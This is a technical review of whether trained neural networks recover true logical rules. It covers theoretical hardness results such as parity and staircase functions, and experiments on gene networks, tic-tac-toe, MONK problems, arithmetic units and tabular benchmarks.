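Learning becomes easier if the learner may express the result in another form. For example, "x1 and x2, or x3 and x4" is the same as "(x1 or x3) and (x1 or x4) and (x2 or x3) and (x2 or x4)". Any set of three rules can similarly be rewritten as "or" conditions joined by "and", with at most three literals in each condition. With 20 inputs, there are only 9,920 such conditions. A learner can start with all of them, delete each one that fails on a positive example, and join the rest with "and". Given enough examples, the result predicts well, but it may contain hundreds of conditions and none of the original rules.

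*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) proves a limit that applies even to learners that may return any kind of predictor. If certain simple pseudorandom generators are secure, then for any fixed power t there is a constant K such that no polynomial-time method can learn all rule sets with up to 2^K rules from nᵗ examples, where n is the number of inputs. The proof uses a specially constructed input distribution. The deletion method is consistent with this limit because it needs more examples as the number of rules grows.

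### Why parity gives gradient descent almost nothing to follow

The best-known obstacle for gradient descent is parity. A parity function is true when an odd number of its k relevant inputs are true, so exclusive-or is the parity of two inputs. Changing any one of those k inputs changes the output, so a rule set for parity needs 2^(k−1) rules with k literals each, or 512 rules for ten inputs.

Suppose a unit has found nine of the ten literals in one of these rules. When all nine hold, the answer is yes in exactly half of the cases, the same proportion as across all inputs. The partial rule predicts the answer no better than an empty one, so the unit gets no credit until it has all ten literals.

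The argument also works for other kinds of units. A gradient is an average over examples, and the label affects it only through its correlation with some function of the inputs. If all input combinations are equally likely, two different parities agree on exactly half of them, so they are uncorrelated. A function with values between −1 and 1 can't correlate strongly with many of these parities, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. With 20 inputs there are 2²⁰ parities, so the average squared correlation is at most about one in a million, equivalent to a correlation of 0.001. An average over n examples has a random error of about 1/√n, so detecting such a correlation would take about a million examples, roughly as many as there are possible inputs.

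The data are enough to determine the right parity. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the label is the sum of the relevant inputs, so each example is a linear equation. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve such equations, needs only about as many examples as there are inputs. For 20 inputs, 25 random examples are enough about 97% of the time.

### From some parities to every large parity

Kearns proved in 1998 that any statistical-query method needs exponentially many queries to learn some parity function. Each query returns an approximate average over the data, never a single example. Gradient descent on the average error is one of these methods.

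Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out two gaps between this theorem and practice. The theorem allows tiny worst-case errors in the averages, while the errors in real training are random. It also proves only that each method fails on some parity, although in practice training fails even when the target is known in advance to be the parity of all inputs.

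They close both gaps for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and random starting weights drawn from a normal distribution. Training adds random noise to every step and maximises correlation with the label instead of minimising squared error. For any fixed parity of k inputs, with k large enough, the correlation achieved almost certainly stays below e^(−k/18) unless the number of units or steps is exponential in k. A network with only k + 1 hidden units could represent the parity exactly, so the failure comes from training.

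The theorem's constants are large, however. With 100 hidden units, a million steps, 2,000 inputs and a noise variance of 1, it covers only parities of at least 1,990 inputs, though in practice training also fails on parities of far fewer.

The starting weights matter too. Shoshani and Shamir note that a threshold unit can have a much larger gradient if its weights are equal on the relevant inputs and zero elsewhere, but random weights almost never look like this. They also mention earlier work in which a specially designed network learned any parity by gradient descent, because its starting weights made it carry out Gaussian elimination. So any theorem about a fixed target has to assume a reasonably ordinary network.

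### What this implies for rule sets

Three short "and" rules are very different from the parity of 1,990 inputs, but other rule sets can express smaller parities. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) states the statistical-query limit for parities of P inputs, where P grows with the total number of inputs d. If P is log₂ d, the parity can be written as d/2 rules with log₂ d literals each, or 512 rules with ten literals each for 1,024 inputs. Statistical-query methods therefore can't learn all rule sets of this size in polynomial time, at least when the averages they use have realistic precision. The argument doesn't apply to a fixed number of short rules.

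*Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) claims a limit on learning one kind of M-of-N rule, a majority vote over an unknown fixed fraction of the inputs. This is surprising because each voting input helps predict the result on its own. If 501 of 1,000 inputs vote, each of them agrees with the result 51.8% of the time, and counting agreements in about 40,000 examples would identify nearly all the voting inputs. The theorem allows worst-case errors in the gradient, which might hide such small correlations, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

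### Hard targets without traps

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which getting stuck in spurious minima, the problem described earlier, isn't the main reason training fails on parity. The model is a tree tensor network, in which every node combines its inputs using a small table of trainable numbers and passes the result up the tree. A node can represent "and", "or" or exclusive-or exactly, and the whole tree can represent any formula that uses each input once, such as "x1 and x2, or x3 and x4".

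Furman and colleagues prove that if the network can represent the target, no minimum-norm solution is a bad local minimum. A minimum-norm solution has the smallest sum of squared weights among all weight settings that give the same function. The network can also represent every parity, so the statistical-query limit still applies.

For parity, training could become extremely slow near the point where every number in the tables is ½. There, the network gives yes and no equal weight, whatever the inputs. Moving a small distance r from this point lowers the error by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1), where n is the number of inputs. For 32 inputs and a distance of 0.1, this is 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant. The network isn't trapped at this point, but the error has almost no slope nearby for training to follow.

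The theorem also doesn't guarantee that nodes become recognisable gates. As with the earlier network of squaring units, a rotation can change the individual nodes without changing the function the network computes.

### Staircases

Parity is hard because none of its parts is useful alone. Research on staircase functions makes this idea precise. If inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, any yes/no function is a weighted sum of products of inputs:

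- "x1 and x2" is (1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2)/4.
- Exclusive-or is (1 − x1x2)/2.
- "Not all equal" is (3 − x1x2 − x1x3 − x2x3)/4.

A function has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. "x1 and x2" has this property, because x1 and x2 each appear alone before their product. The other two functions don't, because their first product adds two inputs. "Not all equal" is difficult both because the data don't determine its rules and because gradient descent has no single input to start from.

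Abbe and colleagues proved in a 2022 paper that a network can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs only if the function has this property. The proof covers functions that depend on a fixed number of the inputs, uniformly random data, and very wide networks with one hidden layer that see each example once. Such networks can also learn almost every function that has the property. One exception is x1 + x2 + x1x3 + x2x4, whose symmetry keeps certain pairs of weights equal, so the network can't distinguish x1x3 from x2x3. Rule sets have rather special coefficients, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular rule set is learnable.

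Rule sets in which no input appears both plain and negated are a more encouraging case. Turning on an input that appears only plain can change the answer from no to yes but never from yes to no, so that input alone correlates with the answer. An input that appears only negated has the opposite effect, so it also correlates with the answer. With uniform inputs, such rule sets always have the merged-staircase property. The condition that makes the shortest rule set unique therefore also gives gradient descent a signal to start from.

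### How large a leap costs how much

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) considers functions that need larger steps. A function can be written as a sum of products of its inputs. Its leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds, when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. An "and" rule has a leap of 1, exclusive-or and "not all equal" have a leap of 2, and the parity of k inputs has a leap of k. The paper's main conjecture is that training time grows roughly as d^L, where d is the total number of inputs and L is the leap or 2, whichever is larger.

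Intermediate steps can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. With 100 inputs, the conjecture implies that learning a product of six inputs takes on the order of 10¹⁰ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. This falls to 10⁴ if the target also includes the product of the first three inputs, and to about 100 if it includes the first input, the product of the first two, and so on up to all six. In an experiment with 100 inputs and 300 hidden units, the error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned to use another group of inputs.

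Only parts of the conjecture have proofs. For yes/no inputs, the paper proves that methods relying on correlations with the label need at least about d^L queries. The proof that training succeeds applies to Gaussian inputs and a modified procedure that trains one layer at a time and limits the size of the weights.

That proof also describes individual units, which is unusual. For a target that is a single product, many hidden units end up with weights of almost equal size on the relevant inputs, while their other weights hardly change. The sizes are almost equal because of the limit on the weights. Someone could tell from the sizes which inputs matter. But each large weight keeps its initial sign, so they couldn't tell from the signs whether a rule needs "x1" or "not x1".

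*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) defines a broader class of hierarchical staircase functions, which includes merged staircases on a few inputs as a case with two levels. All these results concern whether a network learns the right function, and none of them requires a hidden unit to match a rule.

### What makes rules easier to reach

Short rules are much easier to detect. If the target is a single rule with three literals, the answer is yes 25% of the time when a given literal is true and never when that literal is false. With ten literals, the 25% falls to 0.2%.

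Small groups of inputs also reveal much about a whole set of rules. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a 1989 method by Linial, Mansour and Nisan, who proved that, for uniform inputs, rule sets and similar shallow circuits depend almost entirely on products of relatively few inputs. A learner can measure the label's correlation with each of these products, then add up the products weighted by their correlations. This long sum predicts well, but the method again helps more with prediction than with recovering the rules.

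The argument about parity assumes that each input is true exactly half the time, and it weakens when the inputs are biased. Suppose three relevant inputs are each true 75% of the time. An odd number of them are then true in 62.5% of cases when x1 is true and in 37.5% when x1 is false, so x1 alone gives some information about the parity. *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) proves that random biases usually have this effect, and that gradient descent on a ReLU network with one hidden layer can then learn any function of a fixed number of inputs from about d² examples. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) shows that learning algorithms in general can, for all but finitely many biases, learn any function of k inputs exactly, in a time that grows as a power of d that doesn't depend on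 k.

This matters in practice because few real inputs are perfectly balanced. But the benefit shrinks quickly as parities get larger. For ten inputs with the same 75% bias, the two percentages are about 50.1 and 49.9. Bias also doesn't help with "not all equal", because both rule sets still give the same answer on every input.

Extra units help with short rules because some are likely to start with the right signs. A unit with random starting weights has the right signs for a given three-literal rule one time in eight, so about 16 of 128 units would have them. For a ten-literal rule, the expected number is only 0.125. Extra units also help little with large parities, because Shoshani and Shamir's theorem still applies unless there are exponentially many units.

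More units can also mean that no single unit represents a rule. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) examines networks trained by gradient descent on sets of four-literal rules. The networks learned a code in which several rules share the same units, and this code broke down as the rule sets grew.

Another way around the limits is to let the learner request labels for new inputs. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* proves that this makes rule sets learnable in nearly polynomial time when inputs are uniformly distributed, even if each new input can differ from a training example in only a few places. The learner can easily test a partial rule by changing one part of an input and seeing whether the label changes. This requires someone to label the new inputs, so a fixed data set isn't enough.

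### Checking a rule after training

One counterexample refutes a rule read off a trained network, but confirming that the rule always fits the network's behavior may require checking every combination of input values. With 20 yes/no inputs there are about a million combinations, which is easy, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰, which is too many to check.

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proves that checking whether an extracted rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The result covers rules about ranges of single inputs, rules about weighted sums, M-of-N rules, and rules stating that an output never falls as certain inputs rise.

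The proof turns any logical formula of a standard type into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some input satisfies the formula. Checking the simple rule "the output is always below 1" then means checking that the formula has no solution. The difficulty in this proof comes from the network. For networks of yes/no threshold units, Wurm instead gets the difficulty from the rule's condition, so checking remains hard even for a trivial network if the condition is complicated enough.

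Part of this is easier for networks that consist of exact "and" rules joined by "or". To confirm that the answer is no whenever some "and" condition holds, one only has to find a literal in each rule that contradicts the condition. Confirming a yes can still be hard, because different rules may apply in different cases. In the first rule set for "not all equal", "x1 and not x3" always leads to a yes, although it isn't one of the rules. Confirming this requires checking both values of x2. If x2 is false, "x1 and not x2" applies, and if x2 is true, "x2 and not x3" does. With 50 other inputs instead of one, there could be 2⁵⁰ cases to check.

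## Experiments in which the true rules are known

Most of the proven obstacles concern large parities or worst-case data, so they don't show how often training finds ordinary short rules. Researchers can test this by choosing some rules, using them to label data, training a network on the data, and comparing the rules they read from its units with the originals. Fu tested CFRule in this way but reported only error rates, so it is unclear how many runs succeeded.

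### Four ways to score a network

Suppose the target rules are "x1 and x2" and "x3". There are at least four things to measure:

- Exact recovery is the share of target rules that appear unchanged among the learned ones. A network that learned "x1 and x2 and not x3" and "x3" has recovered one rule out of two.
- Logical equivalence means that the learned rules give the right answer on every possible input. The same network passes this test, because "x3" covers the cases that its longer rule leaves out.
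- Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs exposes rules that only work on the original kind of data, for instance because two inputs always had the same value there.
- The success rate is the share of random starting weights from which training meets one of these standards.

Ordinary test accuracy can't replace them. Test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so they would not expose such rules. A rule that rarely applies also has little effect on test accuracy. Exact recovery can be too strict, because it can penalise a network for settling on one of several equally good rule sets.

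### Gene networks

Perreault and colleagues tested their networks of "and" and "or" units on Boolean networks, which are simple models of how genes switch each other on and off. Each gene has its own set of rules, which determine whether it will be on at the next step based on the current state of all the genes. With 10 genes there are 1,024 possible states. The learner is given some of these states, along with the states that follow them, and has to predict each gene's next state.

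The experiments used four models whose rules are known. The table shows the networks' accuracy with different shares of the possible states, and the accuracy of the best rival method.

| Model | Genes | True rules | With 8% of states | With 16% | With 40% | Best rival with 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammalian cell cycle | 10 | 23 | 92.4% | 98.5% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Fission yeast cell cycle | 10 | 24 | 91.6% | 97.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
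| Budding yeast cell cycle | 12 | 54 | 97.0% | 99.6% | 100% | 70.5% |
| Arabidopsis flower | 15 | 28 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.6% |

The strongest competing method on the two small models was NN-LFIT, which trains a neural network and then approximates it with rules. It did better than the logical networks when only 8% of the states were available, with accuracies of 96.6% and 98.8%. On the two larger models, it did not finish within five hours. Perreault and colleagues write that no competing method reached perfect accuracy even with 80% of the data, but their table shows a symbolic method called LF1T reaching 100% on fission yeast. They took some of the figures from an earlier paper, so the conditions may have differed.

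More importantly for recovery, they compared the learned rules with the true ones. They report that the networks with perfect accuracy found all the necessary rules, though the learned rules did not always match the true ones. In the mammalian model, a network left out the true rule "not x5 and x6". This rule is redundant, because "not x5 and not x10" covers it when x10 is off and "x6 and x10" covers it when x10 is on, so no data could show that the true model contained it. In the Arabidopsis model, a network learned "x7 and x10" and "x7 and not x10" instead of the equivalent single rule "x7". The penalty on large weights should have favoured the true rule, which is shorter.

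With too little data, a network trained on the budding yeast model made a real mistake. Two of the true rules for gene 9 were

- not x6 and x7 and x9 and x10
- not x6 and x7 and x9 and not x11

The network merged two of the 54 true rules into one false rule, "not x6 and x7 and x9". Given the other true rules, this gives the wrong answer only when x7, x8, x9 and x11 are on and x6 and x10 are off, which happens in 64 of the 4,096 states. If everything else were right, the average accuracy across the 12 genes would still be about 99.9%, despite the two missing rules and the false one.

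### Tic-tac-toe

Perreault and colleagues also trained networks on 958 finished tic-tac-toe boards to predict whether × had won. There are eight true rules, one for each line of three squares. In MONK-2, the other problem in the table below, the task is to predict whether exactly two of six attributes have the value 1, which takes 15 "and" rules. The researchers compared their networks with the Rule-based Representation Learner, whose output layer adds up scores for its rules, and with optimal decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees. All figures are averages over five runs, each tested on a different fifth of the data.

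| Problem | Method | F1 | Number of rules | True rules recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (8 true rules) | Neural Logic Network | 100% | 8.0 | 100% |
| | Rule-based Representation Learner | 100% | 313.6 | 75% |
| | Decision diagram | 83.9% | 29.8 | 0% |
| MONK-2 (15 true rules) | Neural Logic Network | 79.2% | 18.6 | 53.3% |
| | Rule-based Representation Learner | 95.3% | 101.0 | 0% |
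| | Decision diagram | 66.7% | 16.6 | 20% |

On tic-tac-toe, the two networks predict equally well, but only one gives a usable list of rules. The Rule-based Representation Learner has about 300 more rules than it needs, and its rules average only two conditions. This is possible because its output layer adds up points from the rules. For example, it can replace "x1 and x2 and x3" with the rules "x1 and x2", "x1 and x3" and "x2 and x3", each worth one point, and require more than two points for a positive prediction. If all three inputs are true, the score is 3, and otherwise it is at most 1. The prediction is always correct, although no hidden unit contains the target rule. When the output layer can only join rules with "or", each hidden unit has to be a correct rule by itself.

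Decision diagrams have a different problem. All their rules begin with the same question, so many rules contain conditions they don't need.

The perfect recovery on tic-tac-toe depends somewhat on the run. In preliminary tests, one network with perfect accuracy learned the three rows and three columns but replaced each diagonal with the rule that × has won if there is no ○ on that diagonal. This rule is true of every finished game. Every line of three includes a square on each diagonal, so ○ can't have won. If the diagonal has an empty square, the game ended early, which means that someone won, and it must have been ×. If the diagonal has no empty square, it consists of three ×s. On an empty board, however, the rule would wrongly give a win for ×.

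A later comparison with ten random seeds gave an F1 of 100% every time. It doesn't include how many of those networks contained the eight true lines, so the rate of exact recovery is unknown.

### MONK-2 and rare rules

MONK-2 is a harder test for networks made of "and" rules. The Neural Logic Network recovered about eight of the 15 rules. Perreault and colleagues put its excess rules at 24%, but this seems to be the difference between 18.6 learned rules and 15 true ones, divided by 15. If eight of the 18.6 were true, about 10.6 were not, which is 71% of 15. Their figure for the decision diagram is 87%, so the gap between the two methods is smaller than they report.

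The rules also differ a lot in how often they apply. The six attributes have 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 2 possible values, which makes 432 combinations. The rule that requires only the third and sixth attributes to equal 1 covers 24 combinations. Three of the rules cover only four each, so a training set with four-fifths of the data would contain about three examples of each. Most of the missing rules may well be rare ones, but the paper doesn't list them.

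The Rule-based Representation Learner recovered none of the true rules, but it had a much better F1 on this problem than the other network, so anyone comparing only their predictions would choose it.

### A unit that counts conditions

"Exactly two of six" is awkward to express only because of the form of the rules. *NEWRON* (Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2021) introduces a unit that can express it much more briefly. Unlike an ordinary unit, it applies a threshold to each input separately and then adds up the results. In the most readable version, every input x has a weight w and a threshold b. The input contributes 1 if it meets a condition and 0 otherwise. The condition is x ≥ b when w is positive and x ≤ b when w is negative. The unit therefore counts how many of its conditions hold, and a unit in the next layer that applies a threshold to this count computes an M-of-N rule.

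Their trained network for MONK-2 has three hidden units:

1. The first unit gives each attribute a contribution of 1 if its value is below 1.1. Since all values are whole numbers from 1 to 4, this counts the attributes equal to 1.
2. In the next layer, one unit comes on if the count is above 1.9, which means at least two.
3. The other unit in that layer comes on if the count is below 2.1, which means at most two.

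The output adds the last two units and is yes if the total is above 1.9, so both have to be on, which happens only when the count is exactly two. A person can check this by hand in about a minute, and the network works without any of the 15 "and" rules. The data don't determine the thresholds exactly, since 1.5 would work as well as 1.1, but the rule is the same either way.

The table compares the accuracy of three versions of the unit with that of other methods on the three MONK problems. The sigmoid version replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth one. The tanh version multiplies two S-shaped curves, so it can also respond to a range of values.

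| Problem | Sharp threshold | Sigmoid | Tanh | Decision tree | Boosted trees | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONK-1 | 94.4% | 100% | 100% | 90.6% | 100% | 100% |
| MONK-2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82.7% | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| MONK-3 | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.2% | 96.2% | 90.3% |

The comparison with ordinary networks on MONK-2 may not be quite fair. Siciliano and colleagues gave them the same number of layers and units as their own networks. With only one unit in the first layer, an ordinary network can't count the attributes equal to 1, because a weighted sum can't treat the values 2, 3 and 4 alike. A wider ordinary network might have done better.

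A network can score highly on MONK-3 without learning both of the true rules. The labels come from two rules, "x5 is 3 and x4 is 1" and "x5 isn't 4 and x2 isn't 3", and the standard training set contains some wrong labels. A network that had learned only the second rule would be wrong on 12 of the 432 combinations, an accuracy of 97.2%. All three versions of the unit and the decision tree scored almost exactly 97.2%. The networks may well have missed the first rule, but the paper doesn't describe the rules in them, and the match could be a coincidence.

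Across 23 data sets, the version with sharp thresholds did worst of the three, and Siciliano and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to train. Its thresholds have no usable slope, so they used the sigmoid's slope instead during training, a method that resembles gradient grafting. They acknowledge that the rules can become very long with sharp thresholds and that the smooth versions give exact rules only if their curves become steep enough. They tried no penalties to encourage shorter rules or steeper curves. They also report only the best network for each data set, so we can't tell how many random starts would have produced a readable solution to MONK-2.

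### How often arithmetic units succeed

Research on arithmetic units has better data on random starts. These units are trained to learn a formula instead of a logical rule, but the aim is still to reach weights of −1, 0 or 1 that a person can read. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) introduced the best-known design, the NALU. One part, the NAC, adds and subtracts inputs. Another part sums the weighted logarithms of the inputs and exponentiates the total, so a weight of 1 multiplies by an input and a weight of −1 divides by it. A trainable gate switches between the two parts. The paper reported that these units extrapolate accurately, giving right answers for numbers outside the training range.

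The evidence consisted of average errors. In *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, Madsen and Johansen (2019) objected that it is hard to say how small an error must be to count as a correct solution, and that a single average doesn't show how much the starting weights affect the result. They proposed training from many random starts and counting the successes. After 4,800 experiments, they concluded that the units had trouble learning arithmetic consistently, especially multiplication.

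A few months later, *Neural Arithmetic Units* (Madsen and Johansen, 2020) proposed replacements and tested them in the same way. In the main experiment, the network receives 100 numbers between 1 and 2. It has to sum two subsets of them, without being told which, and then add, subtract or multiply the two sums. The test numbers range from 2 to 6. A run succeeds if its test error is smaller than that of a solution that is perfect except that each first-layer weight is off by 0.00001. The table shows the share of 100 random starts that succeeded.

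| Task | NALU | Original units without the gate | New units | Plain weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 14% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 14% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Multiplication | 0% | 31% | 98% | Not tested |

A network can pass even this strict test without having readable weights. When the original units succeeded at addition, the weight farthest from a whole number was off by 0.23 on average. Suppose the two sums are a and b. One hidden unit could compute 0.75a + 0.25b and another 0.25a + 0.75b. Their outputs add up to a + b for any numbers, but neither unit computes a or b by itself. In the new units, the weight farthest from a whole number was typically off by only 0.00003.

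With multiplication, the original units also ended close to whole numbers whenever they succeeded, probably because multiplying the two mixtures doesn't give a × b. The product largely determines what the hidden units have to be. Addition needs something besides the data to lead to the readable solution, because the sum doesn't constrain the units in this way.

### What raised the success rate

The biggest improvement for multiplication came with a unit that Madsen and Johansen call the NMU. It multiplies the factors wx + 1 − w for all its inputs x, with weights w between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 includes an input, and a weight of 0 replaces it with 1, which leaves the product unchanged. The factor equals 1 − w(1 − x), which is the factor for a positive weight in Perreault and colleagues' "and" unit. On yes/no inputs, multiplication is "and", so this success rate is also encouraging for logical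 units. The training signal differs, though, because the arithmetic task uses continuous numbers.

Several changes seem to have helped:

- They removed the gate. Both parts of the NALU settled early in training, after which the gate moved to one or the other almost at random. Once it has chosen wrongly, the right part no longer gets a learning signal.
- They gave up division. With a weight of −1, an input of 0.001 multiplies the output by about 1,000, so small changes to the weights can cause enormous errors.
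- They trained the weights directly and cut them off at their limits. The original units compute each weight from two other numbers, and at the start of training the average slope for one of these is zero.
- They added a penalty equal to a weight's distance from the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. It is off at first and increases later, so the weights can approach a solution before the penalty pushes them towards whole numbers.

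The penalty is delayed to keep a unit from settling on whatever rule happens to be closest to its random starting weights. Madsen and Johansen also made some of these changes to the old multiplication unit. Removing division and pushing the weights towards whole numbers improved its success rate, but it still failed when the layer before it had many spare units. The NMU worked with far more spare units.

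A unit can also learn a misleading weight even if its formula is suitable. Madsen and Johansen placed the NMU behind a network that reads handwritten digits and trained the two together to multiply the digits. The image network could learn to output 81 for a 9, and the unit could use a weight of 0.1, since 0.1 × 81 + 1 − 0.1 = 9. The product would still be correct, but the weight would no longer show that the unit includes the digit. Madsen and Johansen had to add another penalty to prevent this. With fixed inputs, such as genes or squares on a board, no network in front of the unit can compensate for a wrong weight.

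### Noise, inputs, spare units and starting weights

Few of these experiments include wrong labels. The gene networks and tic-tac-toe have perfect data, so the high recovery rates are a best case. MONK-3 is the main exception, and the problem there may be a missing rule. That would make sense, because a few wrong labels that hardly affect a common rule can easily outnumber the examples of a rare one.

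More inputs don't necessarily make recovery harder if there is enough data. In the gene experiments, Arabidopsis, the network with the most genes, was the easiest to learn from a given share of the states. Eight percent of the states is about 2,600 examples for Arabidopsis but about 82 for the mammalian model. The number of examples explains this pattern better than the number of inputs does. The rules are short in both cases, and a gene that doesn't appear in a rule only adds one more weight that should be zero.

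The values of the inputs can matter a great deal too. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) contains results for a single NAC layer on addition, with 25 random starts for each range of inputs:

| Training inputs between | Successful starts |
|---|---|
| −0.2 and −0.1 | 0% |
| −1.2 and −1.1 | 28% |
| −2 and −1 | 64% |
| −2 and 2 | 40% |
| −20 and −10 | 84% |

With 25 starts, these rates are uncertain by 10 to 20 percentage points, but the range from 0% to 84% is too wide to be chance. The low rate for −1.2 to −1.1 makes sense because the inputs are nearly equal, so it is hard to tell from the total which of them were added. Madsen and Johansen found something similar for multiplication, where no unit could learn from inputs between 1.1 and 1.2. The success rate therefore depends on the data as well as the unit, and testing only one range could suggest that the NAC usually succeeds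 or that it always fails.

Spare units are harmless, or even useful, if training can switch them off. Perreault and colleagues started with 128 rule units for the eight rules of tic-tac-toe and ended with eight rules, because their procedure resets useless units and later deletes unnecessary ones. Spare units made the old multiplication units fail because there were no suitable starting weights for a large layer of them.

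How much the starting weights matter depends on the problem. Over ten random seeds, the F1 of the Neural Logic Networks didn't vary on tic-tac-toe, but had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points on MONK-2. The method for rounding the weights made a bigger difference on MONK-2. Setting all the weights in a layer to zero, then restoring them one at a time only if this reduced the error, gave an average F1 of 85.9%, compared with 81.3% for the standard method. The average before rounding was 79.1%, so choosing which weights to keep corrected some of the mistakes left by training.

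### Data with no short rule behind it

In a planted-rule experiment, the researcher knows that a short rule exists and usually chooses units that can express it. The choice of units mattered on the MONK-2 problem, where one design needs three hidden units to express the condition and another needs 15 rules. Only the first design solved the problem completely. Success on planted rules that suit the units is therefore little evidence of how a network will do on a problem whose rules have some other form.

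Perreault and colleagues included one such problem, predicting which way a balance scale tips from the weight on each side and its distance from the middle. The rule is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products. This has no short form in terms of "and" and "or", and they note that their network could encode it only by listing all 625 cases. When they treated the weights and distances as categories, their network's F1 was 53.8%, compared with 78.8% for the Rule-based Representation Learner, which can add up evidence.

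The network still produced about 72 rules, with an average of five conditions each. Each one is as readable as a rule of tic-tac-toe, but none is a true rule. The low F1 is a warning here, but the same kind of network also fell well short of a perfect score on MONK-2, which has true rules. An F1 of 75% on unfamiliar data therefore doesn't show whether training missed the rules or there were no short rules to find.

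## Results on real data, where the true rules are unknown

Medical records, bank data and network traffic don't come with a list of true rules. On such data, researchers can measure how well a network predicts, count its rules and their conditions, check whether repeated training produces the same rules, and ask experts whether the rules make sense. A network could pass all these tests without any unit having reached a target rule. Failing one can still reveal an error, because if two runs produce rule sets that make different predictions for the same case, at least one set is wrong.

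### Accuracy against boosted trees and ordinary networks

Models for tabular data are usually compared with boosted trees. Programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM add up the outputs of up to several hundred decision trees, so their models predict well but are far too long to read. Wang and colleagues compared their Rule-based Representation Learner with both programs and with an ordinary ReLU network on 13 data sets. The table shows F1, averaged over the classes, for six of those data sets.

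| Data set | Rule-based Representation Learner | XGBoost | Ordinary network | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (who has a high income) | 80.7% | 80.6% | 73.6% | 5.7 |
| Bank marketing (who opens a deposit) | 76.3% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 3.8 |
| Connect-4 positions | 71.2% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 12.4 |
| Activity (from smartphone sensors) | 98.2% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 6.7 |
| Facebook pages | 90.3% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 38.3 |
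| Fashion (pictures of clothing) | 89.0% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 34.5 |

Across the 13 data sets, the rule network beat XGBoost on eight and lost on five, and their average ranks were almost the same. It beat the ordinary network on ten and lost on two, but this probably overstates the rule network's advantage a little. On the adult data, the ordinary network's F1 is seven points lower, but its accuracy is nearly identical (85.71% against 85.73%). It makes more mistakes on the smaller class than the rule network does, which a different cut-off for "yes" might partly correct.

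Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators*, report slightly better results. In their network, RNS, each logical unit learns whether to be an "and" or an "or". They tested it on the same 13 data sets against 25 other methods. RNS had the best normalised average, 0.857, compared with 0.851 for the Rule-based Representation Learner, 0.847 for XGBoost and 0.806 for the ordinary network.

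Some of the other figures in their table look like copying errors. For eight methods, the tic-tac-toe score is the one that Wang and colleagues report for a set of banknotes. The table also gives an older rule network 95.05% on the activity data, where Wang and colleagues report 5.05%. The errors barely affect XGBoost's scores, so RNS probably does perform about as well as boosted trees, but a lead of one hundredth is weak evidence that one method is better.

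Both networks end in a layer that gives each rule a weight and adds the weights up. Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, set themselves a harder task, because their output unit can only join "and" rules by "or". A hidden unit in their network, DR-Net, computes

y = Σ wx − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

and comes on only if y is exactly 1. That happens when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every input with a negative weight is 0. Weights of 0.3 on x1 and −0.01 on x2 therefore give "x1 and not x2", just as weights of 1 and −1 would. Nobody has to decide which weights are large enough to count, but a stray weight adds a whole condition, so training also has to learn which weights to set to exactly zero.

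| Data set | DR-Net | Random forest | Ordinary deep network | DR-Net's rules (approximate) | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals | 84.4% | 86.5% | 87.1% | 18 | 5.2 |
| Adult | 83.0% | 82.6% | 84.3% | 6 | 13.5 |
| Credit applications | 69.7% | 70.3% | 70.6% | 2 | 6.3 |

These are accuracies, and the numbers of rules follow from the paper's complexity score, which is the number of rules plus the total number of conditions. Qiao and colleagues didn't include boosted trees. On the adult data, Wang and colleagues' network reached 85.7% and XGBoost 86.1%. The two papers prepared the data differently, but the comparison suggests that a strict set of about six rules may lose around three points of accuracy, which seems a modest loss for a model that fits on a page.

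### How much there is to read

Perreault and colleagues counted rules as well as measuring F1. The table leaves out their problems with known rules and the balance scale.

| Data set | Neural Logic Network | Rule-based Representation Learner | Decision diagram | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgames | 99.3%, 9 rules | 99.5%, 462 rules | 97.9%, 19 rules | 99.3% |
| Kidney disease | 98.1%, 7 rules | 98.9%, 35 rules | 97.7%, 3 rules | 99.0% |
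| Wine | 94.4%, 29 rules | 95.6%, 39 rules | 95.9%, 4 rules | 98.2% |
| Adult | 65.4%, 69 rules | 80.3%, 2,855 rules | 60.5%, 6 rules | 70.5% |

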